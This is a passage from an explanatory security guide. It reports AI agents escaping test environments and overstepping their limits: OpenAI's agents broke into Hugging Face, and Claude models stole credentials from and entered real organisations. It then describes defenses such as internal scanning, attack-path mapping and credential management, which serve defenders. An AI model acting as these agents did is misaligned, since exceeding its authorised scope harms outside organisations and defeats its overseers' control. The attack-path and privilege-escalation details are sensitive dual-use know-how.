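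Some of the 700 agents only read results that others had already uploaded, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromises to a single instance of one model. A defender could therefore face a similar intrusion from an attacker running far fewer agents, though that instance could draw on the others' discoveries.

The two companies' accounts differ in several places:

- **The connector.** Hugging Face's timeline has the agents gaining administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43 on 11 July. OpenAI has them reading the credential shortly before midnight and using it around midnight.
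- **Administrator access.** OpenAI's summary claims administrator-equivalent access to only one connected cluster, plus a privileged container in another. Elsewhere its report refers to administrative and host-level access across "multiple" clusters, which is closer to Hugging Face's version.
- **The VPN.** Hugging Face reports that an agent enrolled a compromised node at 21:23 on 11 July. OpenAI's timeline mentions only the outside machine, which joined more than a day later.
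- **The code.** OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository on a branch, a separate working copy of the code, which somebody later deleted. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. It may have been describing what remained after the deletion.

None of these differences changes which controls were missing, but the second affects the assessment of the damage. The most cautious reading is that the agents had administrator rights in at least one cluster and controlled a machine in another. The companies' agreement on the rest is not fully independent confirmation, because they used each other's evidence and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction.

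### Damage, and what held

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests OpenAI was running, and had read operational records of search queries. The company found no tampering with its public models, datasets and applications. Its published packages and container images matched their expected digests, which are fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. This was the most important finding for the many organisations that download software and models from Hugging Face, because an intruder who had altered a popular package could have reached all of its users.

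The figure of five datasets covers only customer content. According to OpenAI, the agents also took the source code, production database credentials, tokens for Hugging Face's messaging system and dozens of keys to other firms' services. Hugging Face's first disclosure had mentioned "several credentials". Attackers can use stolen credentials later, so the company had to revoke and replace them even where it saw no sign of use.

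Some permission checks worked. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got onto a worker and obtained temporary credentials for its node. Those credentials let the agent read information about that node and its container, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for secrets. If every account in the cluster had been that limited, the intrusion would have been much smaller. Another agent got further because it could use a worker's account that had permission to read the connector's secret.

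The pull request is weaker evidence. It ended without a merge or a release, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish who closed it. A required review may have protected the main code, or the agents may have stopped.

The agents' aims also limited the harm. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They apparently did not aim to extort the company or shut it down. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agents had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A criminal's agents with the same access would have had little reason to be so careful, so the small amount of damage does not show how well the defences worked.

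### Was it an AI story?

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that a security engineer would see the intrusion as "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". OpenAI had put models trained to find weaknesses into an environment where every agent could reach one shared service. The service had internet access so that it could download software, and many agents logged in to it with the same credential. People who build isolated environments, such as those inside web browsers, have long assumed that something will eventually break out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. OpenAI had not added such barriers, and Horatau argues that almost everything OpenAI's report presents as capability came from the model and its environment together.

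Horatau mainly criticises OpenAI's test environment, but the argument applies just as well to Hugging Face. noze points to three ordinary misconfigurations at Hugging Face: the connector had administrator rights, and a VPN key and a signing key were both stored where a compromised program could read them. A system uses a signing key to mark tokens as genuine, so the agents could use a copy to make their own valid tokens. A person with the same access could also have used all three misconfigurations, and an audit could have found them.

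The companies' emphasis on how new the attack was also warrants some caution, because an unprecedented attacker makes the victim and the source of the attack look less careless. Even so, OpenAI concedes in its report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

The objection is right about the weaknesses and the remedies but less convincing on capability, because there is some evidence that the outcome depended on the model as well as the environment. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and agents running a more persistent internal research model started in the same kind of environment and shared a message board. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the technique for running commands on a worker, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets. The research model produced the main chain,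 from the worker to the connector and the VPN. The agents had different tasks and started at different times, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference in results is hard to explain by the environment alone.

Schneier on Security compared the intrusion to the Internet Worm of 1988, also known as the Morris Worm, because both were experiments that escaped. The worm carried a small, fixed set of techniques and could not invent another if none of them worked on a machine. A conventional scanning program has the same limitation, but it can easily make more than 17,600 requests in an afternoon, so the number of actions in this intrusion is not remarkable in itself. The important difference is that the agents learned from failures, as those in Zero Energy did, went back to earlier leads, and looked for another route when one closed. Hugging Face described this as "a step increase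 in the number of paths an attacker can test", along with faster replacement of the paths that fail.

The agents also combined the weaknesses quickly. By Hugging Face's timing, they had administrator rights 6 hours and 36 minutes after their first command on a worker. They got there by using a flaw in the dataset software, a node's credentials, a set of readable secrets and a mistake in the setup of the connector's account. An audit that rated each of these separately might have called several of them minor. noze suggests that the account mistake was years old. If so, it had apparently done no harm until the agents combined it with the other weaknesses.

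No human team started from the same worker with the same information, so we don't know how much faster the agents were than human attackers would have been. Skilled testers who already knew the route might also have covered it in an evening, but they would have had to find it first, which took the agents thousands of failed attempts.

This affects the order in which a defender fixes things. Many organisations have put off fixing known weaknesses because an intruder would need the patience to find several others first. The small company's backup account is probably one of these. An intruder on the payroll clerk's laptop is now much more likely to find a way to that account than five years ago, even though its permissions are no more dangerous.

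## Scanning from the inside to see what an intruder sees

Most of the weaknesses the agents combined at Hugging Face were visible only from inside its network. A defender can look for similar weaknesses by scanning the network from a position an intruder might hold. A scan is an automated survey of the machines on a network, the services they run and the known weaknesses in those services.

### What a scan does

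The stages have changed little since NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* described them in 2008:

1. The scanner sends a short message to every address in a range and notes which machines reply.
2. It tries a set of port numbers on each of those machines to find open services.
3. It identifies the software behind each service, often from the greeting that the service sends to anyone who connects. The greeting may include a name and version number.
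4. It looks up that version in a database of known weaknesses and reports any matches.

Each stage involves some guesswork. A service on the port that web servers normally use is probably a web server, but an administrator can run something else there or change the greeting the service sends. The scanner reports possible weaknesses but doesn't prove that anyone could exploit them. That takes a penetration test, in which testers try to break in with the owner's permission.

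A defender can also find machines by recording passing traffic and listing those that send or receive it. This is slower than scanning and misses machines that send and receive nothing, but it cannot disturb the machines because it sends no traffic to them.

### Three services from outside, 412 from inside

A hypothetical packaging manufacturer has 200 machines: 130 laptops and desktops, 24 servers, 18 printers, 20 phones and cameras, and 8 controllers that run the packing line. A scan from the internet finds only the website, the VPN and the mail server, because the firewall drops all other connections from outside.

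The security manager then scans the office network, leaving out the packing line, from an ordinary sales laptop. This time 161 machines reply, offering a total of 412 services. The machines haven't changed, but the laptop's connections don't pass through the edge firewall. Most of the services are there for a good reason. A printer, for example, has to accept print jobs. The manager sorts the worrying services into four groups, and a machine can appear in more than one.

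| Finding | Invented example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten machines | 6 machines missing from the company's inventory, including the server of an accounting system it replaced in 2021 | Nobody updates or watches them |
| Unpatched software | 31 machines running versions with known weaknesses | An intruder may be able to take them over without a password |
| Default passwords | 14 printers and cameras that accept the manufacturer's password | Some printers store a login for the file server so that they can save scanned pages there |
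| Management interfaces | 9 login pages for controlling servers, backups and network equipment | Anyone who logs in controls the system behind the page, and sales staff have no need to open it |

Forgotten machines are common in real companies too. Palo Alto Networks' *Don't Leave Them to Their Own Devices* (2025) reports that 32.5% of network-connected devices are unmanaged and over 21% have known vulnerabilities. The company sells products for finding and protecting such devices, so the figures also serve as advertising.

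The best large comparison of the views from inside and outside a network comes from homes. *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used scans of 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes, which people started from their own computers with Avast's antivirus software in December 2018. From inside, more than 93% of home routers offered an administration page. When the researchers compared one day's data with scans of the whole internet, only 3.4% of routers exposed a web page to the outside.

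Of the exposed routers, 51.2% had a known weakness or a guessable password, compared with 25.8% of the hidden ones. But far more routers were hidden. These percentages imply that out of every 1,000 routers, an outside scan could find about 17 weak ones and would miss about 250.

About 30% of routers made by TP-Link, the most common brand, accepted a weak password, nearly always the same factory default. The scanner could test only 2.5 million of the 3.8 million TP-Link routers, so the share among those tested was closer to half.

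The sample of homes was not random, because everyone in it had antivirus software and used Windows. Avast also alerted people to the problems it found, and Kumar and colleagues note that some may have fixed them before the scan used in the study. The percentages are old and don't apply to offices, but the reason for the gap does, since a company's firewall hides its printers in the same way.

Part of that protection is disappearing. IPv6, the newer addressing system, can give every device a public address, so networks that use it no longer need the address translation that hides internal machines. In *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025) scanned IPv6 networks that a commercial database classed as residential, including some small offices. They received replies from 14.9 million addresses inside these networks and reached 11 times as many HP printers as the search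 engine Shodan found on the entire older (IPv4) internet. A firewall can still block such connections if its rules cover IPv6, so a company should run its outside scan over both IPv4 and IPv6.

The most quoted figure for company networks comes from Zero Networks' *80% of Enterprise Servers Are Wide Open Once Attackers Get Inside* (2026), which reports that 80% of servers are reachable from anywhere inside the network. It analysed 54 trillion events from a month of activity in 312 "enterprise environments". Zero Networks has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells segmentation, which divides a network so that systems can connect only where a rule allows it.

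The company doesn't explain how it chose the 312. Zero Networks' *Top 10 Lateral Movement Risks in Enterprise Networks* (2026) refers to "monitored servers". An earlier study by the company used customers' networks and penetration tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Routine internal access, not exploits, drives cyber risk* (2026). The new sample probably also consists largely of customers and prospective customers. Their networks might be less secure than average, which would explain their interest in segmentation, or more secure, if some had already installed it.

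"Reachable" also means only that a machine can connect to the server. An intruder would still need a password or a weakness to get in. The vendor also reports that 87% of servers accept remote-login connections from broad internal sources, but that only 12% of organisations have direct administrative pathways from users' machines to servers. These two figures are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if the first counts connections that the network would permit and the second counts something narrower, such as connections that staff make. The 80% is best read as a sign that open internal networks are common, and a company can measure its own share in an afternoon.

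### Running the scan

The first step is to get written permission from whoever owns the systems, because an unauthorised scan can break the law and looks like an attack. It should list the addresses that may be scanned, the hours, the people responsible and who can stop the scan. Scanning systems that belong to a cloud provider or a supplier may need separate permission.

An AI agent that does the scanning needs tighter limits because it is an automated insider and could exceed its task, as OpenAI's agents did. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents on a live university network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A person watched every session and could stop the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. A company should also block the agent's route to anything outside the scope, so that staying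 within it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

Next, the company chooses its starting points. A scan from a sales laptop shows what an intruder could do after a salesperson opens a malicious attachment. The guest Wi-Fi, a VPN connection, the public web server and a machine in the cloud each need their own scan, because an intruder may be able to reach different systems from each. The sixty-person company should also scan from the machine that runs its email agent, in case someone takes over that machine. If the testers will scan from both outside and inside and are meant to work without prior knowledge, NIST recommends scanning from outside first, before they learn things a stranger wouldn't know.

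The company should then scan each machine twice, once without a login and once with an administrator's login. The first scan shows roughly what an intruder with no password would see. The second can read the exact software versions and settings, including those of programs that don't accept connections. Its results are more accurate and more useful for making repairs.

The login is itself a risk, because an account that can inspect every machine is as attractive to an intruder as the small company's backup account. The guidance on *BOD 23-01*, an order from the US cybersecurity agency CISA to federal departments, notes that attackers commonly target such accounts and requires least privilege for them.

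A network scan also misses access that depends on permissions and stored credentials. A list of open ports would not have included the VPN and repository keys that the agents found at Hugging Face. So the company needs to export the permissions of its cloud accounts and search its file shares, scripts and configuration files for saved passwords and keys. The results need as much protection as the credentials, because together they would show an intruder how to break in.

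### From a list to a map

The last step is to join these results into attack paths, which are chains of connections, credentials and permissions that lead from a foothold to a target.

On the map, each machine or account is a point. The security manager draws an arrow from one point to another if an intruder who controls the first could take control of the second. To do that, the intruder needs both a connection to the second and a weakness, password or permission that lets them in.

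At the packaging company, the sales laptop can connect to the old accounting server, which has a known weakness, so an arrow goes from the laptop to the server. Years ago, an administrator saved the backup account's password in a script on that server, so another arrow goes from the server to the backup account. The backup account can log in to every other server, so an arrow goes from the account to each of them.

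To see how far an intruder could get, the manager marks the laptop, then everything its arrows lead to, then everything those points lead to, and continues until a round adds nothing new. Here three rounds are enough to mark every server in the company.

The scanner's report would show little of this. It might list the accounting server as a medium risk because the server holds no current data. It would leave out the saved password and the backup account's logins, because neither is a software flaw. NIST warned in 2008 that several low-risk weaknesses can add up to a serious one, and that a tester who trusts the scanner's ratings may feel falsely confident.

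### What an AI agent adds

A conventional scanner compares what it finds with a list of known vulnerabilities. An AI agent can also read the company's documentation, work out what an unusual server is for, and try to connect findings that the scanner reported separately. Software for mapping attack paths has existed for years, but it only follows the types of links between attack steps that its designers thought of.

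AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of the institute's own research platform. The team worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the real platform but no real data or users. It assumed that an attacker had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to reach other researchers' data. The team tried three methods:

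- A commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws.
- An autonomous agent started with a researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
- A security researcher directed a model step by step, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The second and third methods both uncovered a flaw in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could exploit it in five steps to get into other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find the flaw. One model found it for under £150 in tokens. A basic alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, although a more advanced one flagged some.

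Reading the source code produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many of the flaws were less serious than the model's rating or impossible to exploit. Some reports described the engineers' deliberate choices. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most human time because only the most experienced engineers could sort out the reports.

Other parts of the British government also had trouble sorting findings. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search their public code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, excluding the cost of checking them. One team ran ordinary scanners first and had models combine the results into attack paths. The models could trace a weakness from one service into another, which the centre says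 traditional scanners can't do. But they produced possible findings much faster than people could confirm them. The exercise covered code, not live networks, so it is only indirect evidence about internal scanning.

The university study provides the best comparison between AI agents and human testers. Lin and colleagues gave ten security professionals and several agents the same task on a computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Seven of its twelve subnets were open to the internet and five were accessible only through a VPN, so the test covered both the outside and inside views. Each tester had an account with a student's permissions. The professionals could actively work for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longer agent runs.

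The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses one model to supervise others that investigate several machines at once. The better of its two versions submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall. The score counted technical difficulty as well as severity, but that choice had little effect on this version's rank, as it also came second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings.

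The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and only 6 of its 11 findings were valid. The best agent, which came second, cost $59 an hour at 2025 prices, almost as much as a professional.

The agents and the professionals missed different things. Six of the ten professionals found a weakness in a server's remote management page. An older server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers could not open the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they used text-based tools that could connect despite the outdated encryption. Eight of the professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page, while ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported only minor faults there. ARTEMIS also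 once reported a successful login with a default password when the site had actually sent it back to the login page.

In a follow-up test, the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore noticing the weaknesses. This is encouraging for defenders, who can give an agent the network diagram, inventory and configuration files, while an intruder's agent has to find or guess what they contain.

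The sample was small, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. The models also date from 2025 and are well behind those that completed Zero Energy, so the misses are poor evidence about current agents. The university already scanned its network for weaknesses every month and set deadlines for repairs, yet all ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them administrator-level access. That finding is less likely to become outdated because it concerns the network itself. Most of the weaknesses were each found by only one or two people, so a company that hires one tester, or runs one agent once, should expect to miss many of them.

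### How scans mislead

A machine that doesn't reply to a scan may be switched off, at home with its owner, or behind a firewall that blocks connections from the scanner's position but not from an intruder's. The packaging company's scan missed 39 machines, including the packing line, some laptops that were out with sales staff, and a server that accepts connections only from the finance department. A scan from a finance laptop on another day would give a different list.

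Cloud systems are even harder to scan. A program may start a machine or container, use it for ten minutes and delete it, so a weekly scan will rarely catch it. CISA's order on scanning excludes such short-lived systems, although the first foothold at Hugging Face was in a container. A better way to find them is to query the cloud provider's management system for a list of what is running. SecurityWeek reported that CISA accepts this method for discovering machines. The company can also inspect the template used to start each container, because any weakness in it will be in every copy.

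Some equipment can't be scanned safely. According to *HAVE* (2026), a proposal for checking weaknesses from within each machine, unexpected traffic can trigger safety faults in the controllers that run industrial machinery. NIST adds that some scans can crash older computers. The packaging company therefore lists its controllers using recorded traffic and maintenance documents. It can check whether office machines can connect to them by reading the rules on its network equipment, without sending the controllers anything. It should check this even if staff believe the packing line is cut off from the office, because CISA finds that organisations wrongly believe this about many of their networks.

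False positives are a problem on every kind of network. A scanner that detects an old version number will report that version's known weaknesses even if the supplier has fixed them without changing the number. A real weakness may also be harmless in context. NIST gives the example of a public file server that a scanner flags for sending passwords unencrypted, even though the server doesn't use passwords. Each such mistake adds a false arrow to a map of attack paths, so somebody should confirm the arrows on an important path before the company spends money removing it.

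Even an accurate scan goes out of date within days, as staff install software, administrators change rules and researchers publish new weaknesses. US federal departments must look for new machines every seven days and start a new vulnerability scan every fourteen, whether or not the last one has finished. If a weakness appears at a random moment in a fourteen-day cycle, the next scan starts a week later on average, but an automated intruder may need only one night. It helps to scan more often, and to run an extra scan whenever somebody adds a server or changes a firewall rule. If the company keeps its last results, it can search them for software affected by a newly published weakness the same day, without running a new scan.

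## Managing identities so that a stolen credential opens little

The packaging company's attack path relied on a password that an administrator had saved in a script. Updating the old accounting server would close that route, but anyone who found another copy of the password could still log in to the backup account. The perimeter makes no difference here because a login server checks whether a credential is correct, not who is presenting it. An intruder with a valid credential gets the same access as its owner and leaves much the same log entry.

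The harm from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to, and some keys give access to much more than others. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public AI models. They used up a substantial amount of paid credit, but METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information.

### From a cloud credential to a database

On 10 May 2026, an attacker broke into a marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser. The notebook had a known weakness and was open to the internet. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, reconstructs the intrusion for the cloud security company Sysdig. After the break-in, each step depended on a credential from the one before:

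1. The notebook's machine held two cloud credentials.
2. Those credentials gave access to the cloud account's secrets manager, a service for storing passwords and keys. It contained a key to a gateway server.
3. The key opened the gateway, a machine that administrators pass through to reach internal systems.
4. A file on the gateway contained the password to an internal database, and the attacker copied the contents.

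Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the report's timeline runs for about 69 minutes. The attacker began collecting credentials 62 minutes before first using one on the cloud account. The last database query came less than six minutes after that first use.

Clark concludes that an AI agent chose the steps after the break-in. The recorded commands included a planning note, and the agent guessed at the database's contents in a way that a prepared script would not. The inference is reasonable, though it comes from a company that sells detection tools. Alger (2026) goes further than Clark, reporting that the attack was "driven entirely by AI". A person could have used the same four credentials, but probably not in six minutes without knowing the route beforehand.

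### The identity snowball

An intruder takes over one machine, uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, and collects more accounts from those. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) called this an identity snowball in *Heat-ray*.

A stolen credential can open many services because people don't want to log in again for each one. Under Kerberos, the login system that Active Directory uses, an employee proves their identity once, with a password or a smartcard. The login server then issues a ticket, which the laptop stores and exchanges for narrower tickets to individual services. An intruder who controls the laptop can exchange the stored ticket in the same way. If the employee is an administrator on ten other machines, the intruder can take over all ten and steal the credentials of others who log in to them.

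The three Microsoft researchers measured the danger in one large organisation, using eight and a half days of login records from March 2007 that covered about 198,000 machines and 92,000 accounts. They drew a map like the packaging company's, with arrows for logins, group memberships and administrator rights. They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had used. An intruder starting from any one of 981 of these could take over more than 1,000 others.

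Their software, Heat-ray, looked for the changes that would break up the map most, and the researchers accepted the ones that would still let people do their jobs. The first round of 78 changes cut the 981 machines to 453. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours in all, 41 were left. The researchers doubted the number could reach zero, because some accounts with wide powers have to log in somewhere.

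Some of the changes removed administrator rights from groups with thousands of members. Others stopped administrators from using powerful accounts on ordinary machines, or rewrote scripts that logged in to many machines with one powerful account. A rewritten script creates a temporary account on each machine, uses it for the work, then deletes it, so the powerful account never leaves a ticket on the machine. Rewriting one script took fewer than 20 lines of code.

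Simpler rules did much worse. When the researchers confined up to 3,000 powerful accounts to a single machine each, 776 of the 1,000 starting points still led to more than 1,000 machines. An organisation therefore needs the map to know which logins matter.

Nobody tested these numbers by attacking the organisation. The map treats administrator rights as enough to take over a machine, although Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge that segmentation or a firewall would sometimes prevent this. The data are also old and come from one organisation. But there are now well-documented cases of identity snowballs inside large companies' networks, whereas the researchers knew of none in 2009. noze describes three ways the agents moved around inside Hugging Face, all of which relied on identities rather than software flaws.

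### Listing the accounts

A company can't protect accounts it has forgotten, so it should start by listing them all. The sixty-person company will have more than sixty human accounts once it counts those of former employees and contractors and the separate accounts that administrators use for privileged work. Machine identities are harder to find because only some are on the login server. Others exist only inside one application, in a cloud account or at an outside supplier that issued a key.

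For each identity, the list should record who is responsible for it, what it does, where its credential is stored, when it was last used and when it expires. The storage location is easy to leave out, but it helps the company work out which credentials to replace after an intrusion. If an intruder has controlled the backup server, for example, the company needs to replace every credential stored there.

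The email agent should have its own identity rather than use an employee's. The company can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's in the log, and can switch the agent off without locking the employee out.

The company can first use the list to close accounts with no owner or purpose. It is safer to disable such an account for a few months before deleting it, in case a quarterly report depends on it. Closing these accounts does not make the ones still in use any harder to steal.

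### Default, weak and shared passwords

Manufacturers publish default passwords in manuals, and an agent can try them on every device it finds. Replacing these passwords, and any others that are easy to guess, takes little skill or money.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords. Some of the services they entered required no credential. The models were being tested on their hacking ability and had been told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities.

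Credentials played a part in all three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. A security company's scanner installed the package to check it, and the model stole the scanner's credentials and used them to enter more of that company's systems.
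- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials that a debugging page displayed publicly.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password in a file on an outside organisation's machine, used it to become an administrator and collected further credentials. In the assessment, Anthropic also revised its July explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now thinks the models were reckless, and that some of them interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue the task.

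These reports come from the company that built the models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. The models' motives matter a great deal to Anthropic, but they make little difference to an organisation with a weak password, since anyone else could have got in the same way. In one of the systems it entered, Opus 4.7 found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had already created.

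Each system needs a different credential, to limit the damage if one is stolen. A stronger password doesn't protect against theft, since the one that Opus 4.6 found in a file would have worked just as well if it had been forty random characters long.

Suppose 50 systems share one administrator password. A thief who steals it from any of them can open all 50, whereas with separate passwords the thief can open only one. Sharing also makes the password more likely to be stolen, because there are 50 copies of it. If each system has a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A shared password would therefore expose an average of about 20 systems per year, compared with 0.5 for separate passwords.

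Separate passwords lose this advantage if the company keeps all 50 in one spreadsheet. Similarly, giving the small company's backup job a different password for every server achieves little while the backup server stores them all, since an intruder there would take the whole set. Instead, each server could send its own backups, using a credential that can only add files to its own folder. The backup server would then no longer need to log in to anything.

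### Logins that an employee can't give away

Multi-factor login requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. This stops an intruder who has only the password. But an employee who types the password into a fake login page will usually type the code too, and the attacker can use both on the real page before the code expires.

Phishing-resistant login replaces the login code with a passkey, a secret stored on a phone, a laptop or a small hardware device, so the employee has nothing to read out or type into the wrong page. To log in, the employee unlocks the device, which uses the secret to sign a random message from the login server. The signature covers the website's address, and a passkey created for the real site won't work on a lookalike.

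Administrators and anyone with remote access should switch to passkeys first. The company also has to turn off the old login methods, because an attacker will look for a service that still accepts a password alone. The help desk needs a stricter way to replace lost passkeys, or an attacker could get a new one by calling.

Even a perfect login leaves a credential on the computer that an intruder can steal. As Dunagan and colleagues point out, a smartcard user's laptop ends up with the same stored ticket as a password user's. Websites similarly store a small file called a session cookie in the browser to keep the user logged in. An intruder on the payroll clerk's laptop can wait for the clerk to log in and then use the session. Phishing-resistant login makes it much harder to get in through the clerk's account, but it does little once the intruder controls the laptop.

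### Tokens that expire

Programs can't confirm a login on a phone, so most companies give them a long-lived key instead, often in a settings file. The key works until somebody replaces it, and people forget where they have left such keys. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes a November 2025 case that Sysdig investigated. An attacker found valid test credentials in public cloud storage, moved through 19 cloud identities and gained full control of the account within eight minutes.

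The alternative is to tie the credential to a workload, meaning one program running in a particular place, such as the small company's nightly backup job. The cloud provider or cluster that runs the program can confirm which workload is requesting a credential and issue a token that expires after an hour. The program requests a new token when it needs one, so nobody has to store a permanent key that could be left in a public folder.

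How much a token's expiry helps depends on whether the intruder still has access to the machine. Suppose a program receives a one-hour token at 14:00 and an intruder copies it at 14:20. If the intruder then loses access to the machine, the copy works elsewhere for 40 minutes, until 15:00, whereas a copied permanent key could still work the next year.

If the intruder still controls the machine, they can copy the new token when the program renews it at 15:00, and do the same at each renewal that afternoon. If the company removes the intruder at 18:10, the token issued at 18:00 will work until 19:00 unless the services that accept it can cancel it early. Five-minute tokens would shorten the access that remains after the removal, but the intruder would have had the same access for the four hours before it.

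In the May 2026 intrusion, the attacker waited 62 minutes before using the cloud credentials, so one-hour tokens would have expired by then. But the notebook was still vulnerable, so the attacker could have returned to it for new ones, and another attacker might not have waited at all. At Hugging Face, the agents could request new tokens whenever they controlled a node.

Dunagan and colleagues tested an even more favourable assumption, in which each ticket disappeared right after login and no login in the records happened again. From a sample of 100 starting machines, the median intruder could still reach more than 700 others within a day. The intruder only had to be on a machine when the next person logged in. Expiring tokens therefore need to be combined with the restrictions on where powerful accounts log in.

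Some systems also tie each token to a second secret that cannot leave the machine, so a copied token doesn't work on another machine, even before it expires. An intruder can still use the token by sending requests through the original machine, and the only way to end that access is to clean or rebuild the machine.

### Where programs keep their secrets

Some secrets have to last longer than an hour, because many older systems and outside suppliers accept only a password or a fixed key. These secrets tend to end up in scripts, shared folders, source code and settings that every program on a machine can read. An intruder who takes over one of those programs gets the secrets of all the others.

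A secrets manager keeps credentials in one place, releases each one only to identities with permission to read it, and records each request. This protects the small company's database password from an intruder who has taken over an unrelated program on the same server. When the company moves a password out of a script, it should also change the password, because deleting the line doesn't remove the copies in old versions, backups and other people's folders.

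The secrets manager in the Sysdig case didn't stop the attacker, because the stolen cloud credentials had permission to read the gateway's key. How well a secrets manager protects its contents depends on what each account is allowed to do. Once a program has fetched a secret, an intruder who controls the program can read that secret too.

Programs that open files from strangers should run in an isolated place with no useful credentials in it. The scanner that Mythos 5 exploited existed to install untrusted software and see what it did, yet it could reach credentials that opened other systems. Hugging Face's preview workers had much the same flaw.

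An AI agent that reads outside messages belongs in the same category. The small company's email agent needs a credential to look up customer records, but that credential doesn't need to be in the language model's input. The lookup tool can fetch the credential itself, add it to the request and return only the record. An attacker who hijacks the agent through an email can then still misuse the lookup tool, but can't get the agent to reveal a credential that the model never received.

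### Signing keys

A few keys, above all the signing keys that mark tokens as genuine, need more protection than a secrets manager provides. noze explains that once the agents at Hugging Face had copied a signing key, they could forge tokens instead of stealing them. Expiry does not prevent this, because a forger can make a new token whenever the last one expires.

A hardware security module is a device that creates a signing key and uses it internally. A program sends the module data and gets back a signature, but no command makes the device release the key. Cloud providers rent out the same function, so a small company doesn't have to buy the equipment. If the Hugging Face key had been in such a module, the agents could not have taken a copy.

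The intruders might still have used the key, because anyone who takes over a program allowed to request signatures can have the module sign false tokens, which it cannot distinguish from real ones. But each request has to go through that program, where the company can log it and limit the rate. Once the company removes the intruder, the forgery ends when the last false tokens expire. If an exportable key is stolen, the company has to create a new one and make every system stop trusting the old one.

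Some signing keys can't be moved into hardware. Active Directory keeps the key that protects its tickets in its own database, and an intruder who copies that key can forge a ticket for any account. A company that runs Active Directory therefore has to guard the login server that holds the database, and should let administrators log in to it only from machines they don't use for email or browsing.

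## Limiting what each account and each AI agent may do

When the payroll clerk at the sixty-person company opens a folder on the file server, the login server first confirms that the request comes from the clerk's account (authentication). The file server then checks whether that account may open the folder (authorisation). A thief with the clerk's credential passes the first check, so only authorisation limits what the thief can do next. Authorisation kept one of the agents at Hugging Face from reading the cluster's secrets.

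### Effective permissions

An account's settings page rarely lists everything the account can do. Accounts also get permissions from groups and from roles, which are named bundles of permissions that a person or program can take on. Some permissions lead to others. For example, an account that is allowed to read another account's password can do everything the other account can. An account's effective permissions are all those it holds or can obtain in these ways.

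Hugging Face uses the cluster software Kubernetes. The official Kubernetes guide to permissions, *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, lists many of these shortcuts. Several involve a namespace, a named area of a cluster that usually holds one team's programs.

| Permission | What else it gives |
|---|---|
| List the secrets in a namespace | The contents of those secrets, as well as their names |
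| Create a workload | Secrets in the same namespace, and the rights of any machine identity there |
| Create a workload with special privileges | Control of the node it runs on |
| Issue tokens for a machine identity | Everything that identity may do |
| Assign roles without the usual limit | Rights that the account never had |
| Change a namespace's labels | Possibly a weaker security policy, or access to blocked services |
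| Read through a node's management connection | The ability to run commands in every container on that node |

A reviewer who looked only for accounts with "administrator" in their role would miss all of these. To find an account's effective permissions, the reviewer can work outwards:

1. List the permissions that the account holds directly or through groups and roles.
2. Cross out any that a company-wide rule forbids.
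3. Check whether any of the rest lets the account read a credential, run a program under another identity, or change a role. If so, add the permissions it would gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the additions until nothing new appears.

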